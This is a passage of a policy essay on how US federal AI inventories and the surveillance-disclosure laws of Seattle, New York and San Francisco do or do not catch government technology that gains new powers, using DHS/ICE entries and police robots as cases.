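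An AI use-case inventory is a published list of an agency's AI systems and what each is used for. In December 2020, President Trump ordered agencies to compile these inventories, and the Advancing American AI Act made them a legal requirement two years later. The White House budget office, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), sets the details. Its April 2025 memo, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, makes each agency's chief AI officer responsible for the inventory.

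OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) gave agencies until 22 December 2025 to submit their lists and until 28 January 2026 to publish them. Each entry covers details such as the system's purpose, outputs, stage of development and supplier. Agencies must also say whether a use is "high-impact", meaning its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. For high-impact systems in full use, they must answer further questions about testing, staff training, fail-safes and appeals.

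Someone looking for drift could compare a system's entries from one year to the next. The description of outputs should change if software that produced a score begins to issue notices. This description can also show that a system passes information to a body that can act. In an archived version of the Department of Homeland Security's (DHS) *Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory* (2025), the border agency's entry for a sea surveillance system mentions alerts that could lead other agencies to intercept a boat. The 2025 form also includes a question about the type of AI. One possible answer is "agentic", which DHS AI Explorer's *Glossary* defines as AI that can take actions in the real world with limited human oversight.

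OMB's 2025 form has no direct question about whether a system can act without a person's approval. The 2024 inventory recorded something close to this. New America's *DHS Must Continue Publishing Its AI Inventory* found that at least 58 of the department's entries mentioned automation, but that the department marked only one as significantly affecting rights or safety without human intervention. The two figures show how much depended on the department's own reading of the question, but they don't prove that it concealed anything, since many of the 58 may have automated something harmless.

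The drafting assistant in the benefits office would be hard to track in these inventories. OMB lets agencies report 20 common uses collectively, including drafting documents, sorting email and managing cybersecurity controls, because it considers a separate entry for every commercial product impractical. If the assistant began sending notices that cut people's payments, the agency should list it individually as high-impact, but it would stay on the common list as a drafting tool until someone recognised the change. An AI system that blocked network traffic, as EINSTEIN did without AI, might also fit under "cybersecurity controls".

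Some systems would not appear in agencies' AI inventories. OMB's definition of AI leaves out software that only follows rules written by people, so an American version of Robodebt could issue hundreds of thousands of debts without being listed. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies do not have to submit inventories, and other agencies leave out AI that is part of a national security system. These exemptions cover Project Maven and the NSA's tools for searching intercepted messages.

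The yearly timetable also allows long delays in disclosure. OMB encourages agencies to update their public lists between deadlines but generally doesn't require it. If the next inventory follows the same dates, an agency that changed a system on 23 December 2025 could wait about 13 months, until late January 2027, to publish the change.

### What auditors found in the inventories

In December 2023 GAO, Congress's auditor, reported that five agencies had given comprehensive information about each use in their early AI inventories, while 15 had given incomplete or inaccurate data. Some had left out the stage of development, which shows whether a system is still being tested or already affects people. Two had listed software that they later decided was not AI.

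GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) found that the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) did not check whether the entries on its list of AI uses described each use correctly. One of the two cybersecurity uses on the list was not AI. In early 2025 the department's inspector general found that it still had no formal process to "identify, review, and validate" the data, according to Biometric Update's *DHS's compliance with AI privacy, civil liberties requirements lacking, IG says*. Nextgov's *DHS must do more to appropriately govern AI, watchdog finds* (2025) reported that DHS officials agreed with the findings.

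By then the department had begun to improve its inventory. The earlier version was flawed, but publishing it had let auditors check it. During 2024 the department reviewed every known use again and searched for ones it had missed, according to DHS (2024). The new list had 158 active uses, 39 of which the department judged to affect rights or safety.

### One department's list from 2024 to 2026

The department's next full inventory, published in January 2026, listed more than 200 active uses, nearly 37 percent more than in July 2025. FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) counted 51 high-impact uses and another 46 that federal policy presumed to be high-impact but DHS decided were not. The department therefore exempted 47 percent of these 97 uses from the stricter safeguards.

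Most of these exemptions rested on the phrase "principal basis". DHS usually said the software only supported a decision. According to Just Security, neither OMB nor the department has publicly explained the phrase, which by its ordinary meaning requires only that the output be an important factor. An official can honestly describe a tool as supportive even if officers follow it nearly every time, so the test is weakest where officers have come to treat the tool's advice as the decision out of habit.

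ELITE, ICE's address-finding tool, was one of the 46. DHS reasoned that the tool's outputs were "limited to normalized address data". The entry describes AI that extracts information from documents such as warrants, but an officer using ELITE also sees a map of people to arrest. OMB's memo may explain the difference, because its rules apply only to the functions that rely on AI, not to the whole system. This sensibly keeps ordinary databases out of an AI policy, but it also makes drift harder to see, since a system often gains the power to act through the software surrounding the model.

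The inventory was more useful on Mobile Fortify, ICE's face recognition app. DHS listed the app as high-impact and admitted that ICE had no fail-safe, appeal process or finished impact assessment for it. The entry came about eight months after officers began using the app in May 2025. It confirmed the press reports and added details that journalists might not have obtained.

ICE's "Hurricane Score" is a useful entry to compare across years. ICE first used the score in February 2019 to estimate, on a scale of 1 to 5, how likely someone under its supervision was to abscond. In a 2024 letter quoted by Fortune (2024), the department's chief AI officer said the score drew on factors such as past violations and time in the programme, and that officers considered it alongside other information.

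| Inventory | What it showed about the score |
| --- | --- |
| December 2024 | In use, with no notice of the result to the person or their lawyer |
| January 2026 | In use and high-impact |
| July 2026 | Retired |

Tech Policy Press described the first of these entries, and FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) described the later ones. The entries show that the tool existed, that it was important, and that its use ended. Congress would also need to know how often officers departed from the score to tell whether it had come to determine how closely ICE watched people.

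The July 2026 update came about three months after OMB's deadline for bringing high-impact uses up to standard, and it changed several other entries. ICE moved its tool for reading licence plates from full use back to a pilot, which can be exempt from the safeguards, and deleted its answers about those safeguards. In January the department had listed a translation tool for immigration interviews as not yet in use, but the July entry gave a start date of June 2025. Anyone relying on the inventory would have learned about a year late that the tool was in use.

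### Seattle reviewed products and overlooked algorithms

Seattle's council passed its ordinance in August 2017 to replace an older law on surveillance equipment. Seattle City Council's *CB 118930* (2017) covers both acquiring and using surveillance technology. To do either, a city department must write an impact report, hold public meetings and win a council vote. The council must vote again if a department wants to change the purpose of an approved technology or the way it is used.

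Young, Katell and Krafft (2019), in *Municipal Surveillance Regulation and Algorithmic Accountability*, studied how this worked and surveyed similar efforts in five other cities. They found notable cases in which city employees did not recognise that a technology under review relied on algorithms or machine learning. The technologies were covered by the law, whose definition included software, but the people filling in the reports overlooked the part that analysed the data because they thought of each product as a single thing with a familiar name.

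Someone who describes a number-plate reader as a camera leaves out the software that reads each plate and checks it against a hotlist. If the supplier later adds software that flags "suspicious" journeys, the city still owns the same cameras under the same name, so staff may not realise they have anything new to report. Young and colleagues recommended that laws distinguish more finely between kinds of analytic and information systems, and that reviews include tools for assessing risk.

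The process of reviewing everything had also bogged down two years after the vote, according to Government Technology's *Seattle Inches Forward on Surveillance Tech Oversight*. Police could keep using existing tools while they waited for a review. Oron (2023), in *Seattle Has Ignored Concerns Over SPD Use of Surveillance Technologies*, reported residents' frustration at weak council oversight of tools such as location tracking and software that extracts data from phones.

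Seattle's council has approved more surveillance since then. In 2024 it voted for police cameras and for software that combines live video with other data. In 2025 it agreed to let police use the city's traffic cameras as well. Opponents lost these votes, but the law did what a disclosure law can do. The council knew about the plan to give traffic video to police, who can act on it, and voted on the plan beforehand.

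### New York's police filed a robot under cameras

New York's Public Oversight of Surveillance Technology (POST) Act requires the police to publish an "impact and use policy" for each surveillance technology, explaining what it can do and what rules apply to it. The city council gets no vote on new technology. The police had 180 days to publish policies for the tools they already had, and they must publish a draft for any new tool at least 90 days before using it. The police department's inspector general, part of the city's Department of Investigation, audits compliance.

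The inspector general's first audit, the New York City Department of Investigation's *Report Assessing NYPD's Response to the Public Oversight of Surveillance Technology Act*, appeared in November 2022. Biometric Update's *NYPD uses obtuse language to avoid revealing what surveillance, biometrics it deploys* quotes its finding that the police had "largely complied", while Seitz, writing about the audit for the Daily Dot, reported that they had broken the law. Both descriptions have some basis, since the police had published policies but had written many of them in very general terms.

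The main dispute was over how the police grouped their tools. They put cameras with different makers and abilities under one policy for "situational awareness cameras". The inspector general called this "contrary to the intent of the POST Act", according to City & State (2023), and warned that the police could avoid publishing a policy for a new tool by adding it to an existing group.

New York City police treated Digidog, a remotely operated four-legged robot, as a kind of situational awareness camera. The inspector general examined it and four other technologies from 2023 in the New York City Department of Investigation's *Report Assessing NYPD's Compliance with the Public Oversight of Surveillance Technology Act* (2024). The police argued that their new tools were "enhancements" of tools that existing policies already covered, City & State (2024) reported. The inspector general recommended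 a separate policy for Digidog and said that the police should group only sufficiently similar technologies, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Recommendations from DOI's 2023 report on NYPD surveillance technologies* (2025).

The word "enhancement" could describe nearly every step by which a monitoring system begins to take actions. A later audit of New York police drones found a clear example. amNewYork reported that the public policy, issued in September 2023, did not fully disclose what the drones could do. The omissions included a device for smashing glass, which allowed a drone to break windows as well as film.

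The audits led to changes. The police accepted 21 of the 24 recommendations the inspector general made in 2024, according to the New York City Department of Investigation. In 2025 the city council amended the Act to require a policy for each distinct technology. The amendments also require the police to give investigators an itemised list of their tools and keep it current. These changes make it harder to group several technologies under one policy, but the Act still gives the council no power to refuse a new tool.

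### The robots that San Francisco almost allowed to kill

In July 2016 a gunman in Dallas killed five police officers and took cover in a college building. After hours of negotiation and gunfire, the police attached about a pound of explosive to the arm of a bomb disposal robot, drove it near him and set off the charge. He is the first person American police are known to have killed using a robot.

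Officers steered the robot and triggered the explosion, so it was not autonomous. The police chief, David Brown, approved the plan. He argued that any other option would have put officers in grave danger, and a grand jury later declined to charge the officers involved. The case is a simple example of drift. Police had bought the machine to inspect and dispose of bombs, and within hours they turned it into a weapon without a new purchase, law or vote.

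California's Assembly Bill 481, signed in 2021, makes it hard for police to leave possible new uses of their equipment unmentioned. Police need their local governing body's approval for "military equipment", which includes remotely controlled ground vehicles and drones, armed or not. At least 30 days before the public hearing, they must publish a proposed policy that lists each type of equipment and its capabilities, cost and authorised uses. The law also covers equipment that a department already owns. Each year the police must report how they used the equipment, and the governing body must decide whether to renew its approval.

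San Francisco's police had 17 robots, 12 of them working, which they used mainly to examine bombs and look into dangerous places. While the city was preparing its policy in 2022, Supervisor Aaron Peskin added a sentence barring robots from using force against anyone. The police replaced it with one that allowed robots to kill when lives were in imminent danger and no other option was better. The department said it had no plan to arm robots with guns but might fit one with explosives in an extreme case.

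On 29 November 2022 the Board of Supervisors approved the policy by 8 votes to 3, after amending it so that only a few senior officers could authorise such an attack. The decision drew protests and worldwide attention. San Francisco ordinances normally need two votes, and the second is usually a formality. In the second vote, on 6 December, the board instead prohibited lethal force by robots for the time being and sent the question back to a committee.

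Disclosure made the decision public before a robot had hurt anyone, but it did not stop the plan by itself. The supervisors had read the sentence, and most of them voted for the plan. Without the state law, San Francisco's police would have had no comparable duty to write down whether their robots could be used to kill. They might never have used one that way, or they might have improvised in an emergency, as police in Dallas did. Supporters of the policy thought it better to set conditions in advance than to leave officers to improvise, which is a fair argument for having the debate, whichever way the vote goes.

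Disclosure was also unusually likely to work in this case, because killer robots are easy to understand and local reporters noticed the sentence before the vote. A sentence allowing an AI assistant to send benefit notices would probably attract much less attention, even if it affected far more people.

### Burden and secrecy

Agencies object that these laws take too much work. In its memo, OMB tells agencies to remove "unnecessary and bureaucratic requirements" that slow the adoption of AI, and Seattle's backlog shows the burden can be real. When every product needs a long report, staff may copy general language from one report to the next, and council members may stop reading. But most of the work goes into describing products in full. An agency could report in a few lines that a system has gained permission to send, block or change something, and leave out spellcheckers and travel bookings.

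Police and security agencies also say that disclosure helps criminals. New York's police made this argument against the POST Act for years before it passed. The argument is strong when the information would show how to avoid detection, such as the location of a hidden camera or the threshold that triggers an alert. It is much weaker when the information is only that a drone can break glass or that software can act without approval.

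OMB lets agencies withhold sensitive details from an entry in the federal AI inventory but tells them to publish the rest. It forbids them to withhold anything merely to avoid embarrassment or hide a violation of the law. The Justice Department says it has leaned towards partial release (DOJ, 2025). Even so, FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement* reported that Patrick Eddington of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, found some of the department's later descriptions ambiguous and said it was hard to tell who was auditing the systems. For secret systems, an agency could give the same information to a legislative committee in a closed session. The federal inventory rules exempt intelligence agencies without requiring anything similar instead.

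### Which features worked

The most valuable feature of these laws seems to be the list of permitted uses, because it covers equipment an agency already has. A law that applied only to purchases would not have covered the Dallas robot. San Francisco's police had to state in writing what their robots could do to people, which meant someone could strike it out. Such a list would also work for software if it stated which records a system may change and which messages it may send.

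The list has force when elected officials must approve a tool before it is used. Under the POST Act, New York's council could read the police policies but could not reject a tool, while elected officials in Seattle and San Francisco could. Approval has often been easy to get, so it is better evidence that legislators knew about a change than that they examined it closely. Holding a second vote after the public has had time to react helped in San Francisco and takes little extra work.

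Of these laws' features, notice of changes bears most directly on drift, and it is the weakest in practice. Seattle requires a new vote when a use changes, but its staff didn't always recognise that their tools contained algorithms. New York's police called new tools enhancements, and DHS decided that systems presumed to be high-impact were merely supportive. In each case the agency judged for itself whether a change mattered. A better trigger for notice would be a fact that an outsider could verify, such as a new credential, a removed approval step or a new recipient of the data.

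Independent audits exposed many of these problems, including the grouped policies, the undisclosed glass breaker and the unverified federal entries. But the audits usually came a year or more after the change, and auditors could compare a system with its description only where a law had required one. Audits therefore work best as a check on the other three features and are a poor substitute for them.

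Dallas is a crude example of a new technical connection, one of the five routes, because police put an explosive on a robot's arm. The police chief made the decision without a vote by the city's elected leaders, and the public learned of it within a day. In San Francisco, the police asked for what amounted to a new legal power, and the supervisors knew about it before anyone could use it. In New York, the police chose to add a technical connection to their drones, and the city council got an independent account of the policy's omission more than a year after the policy was published.
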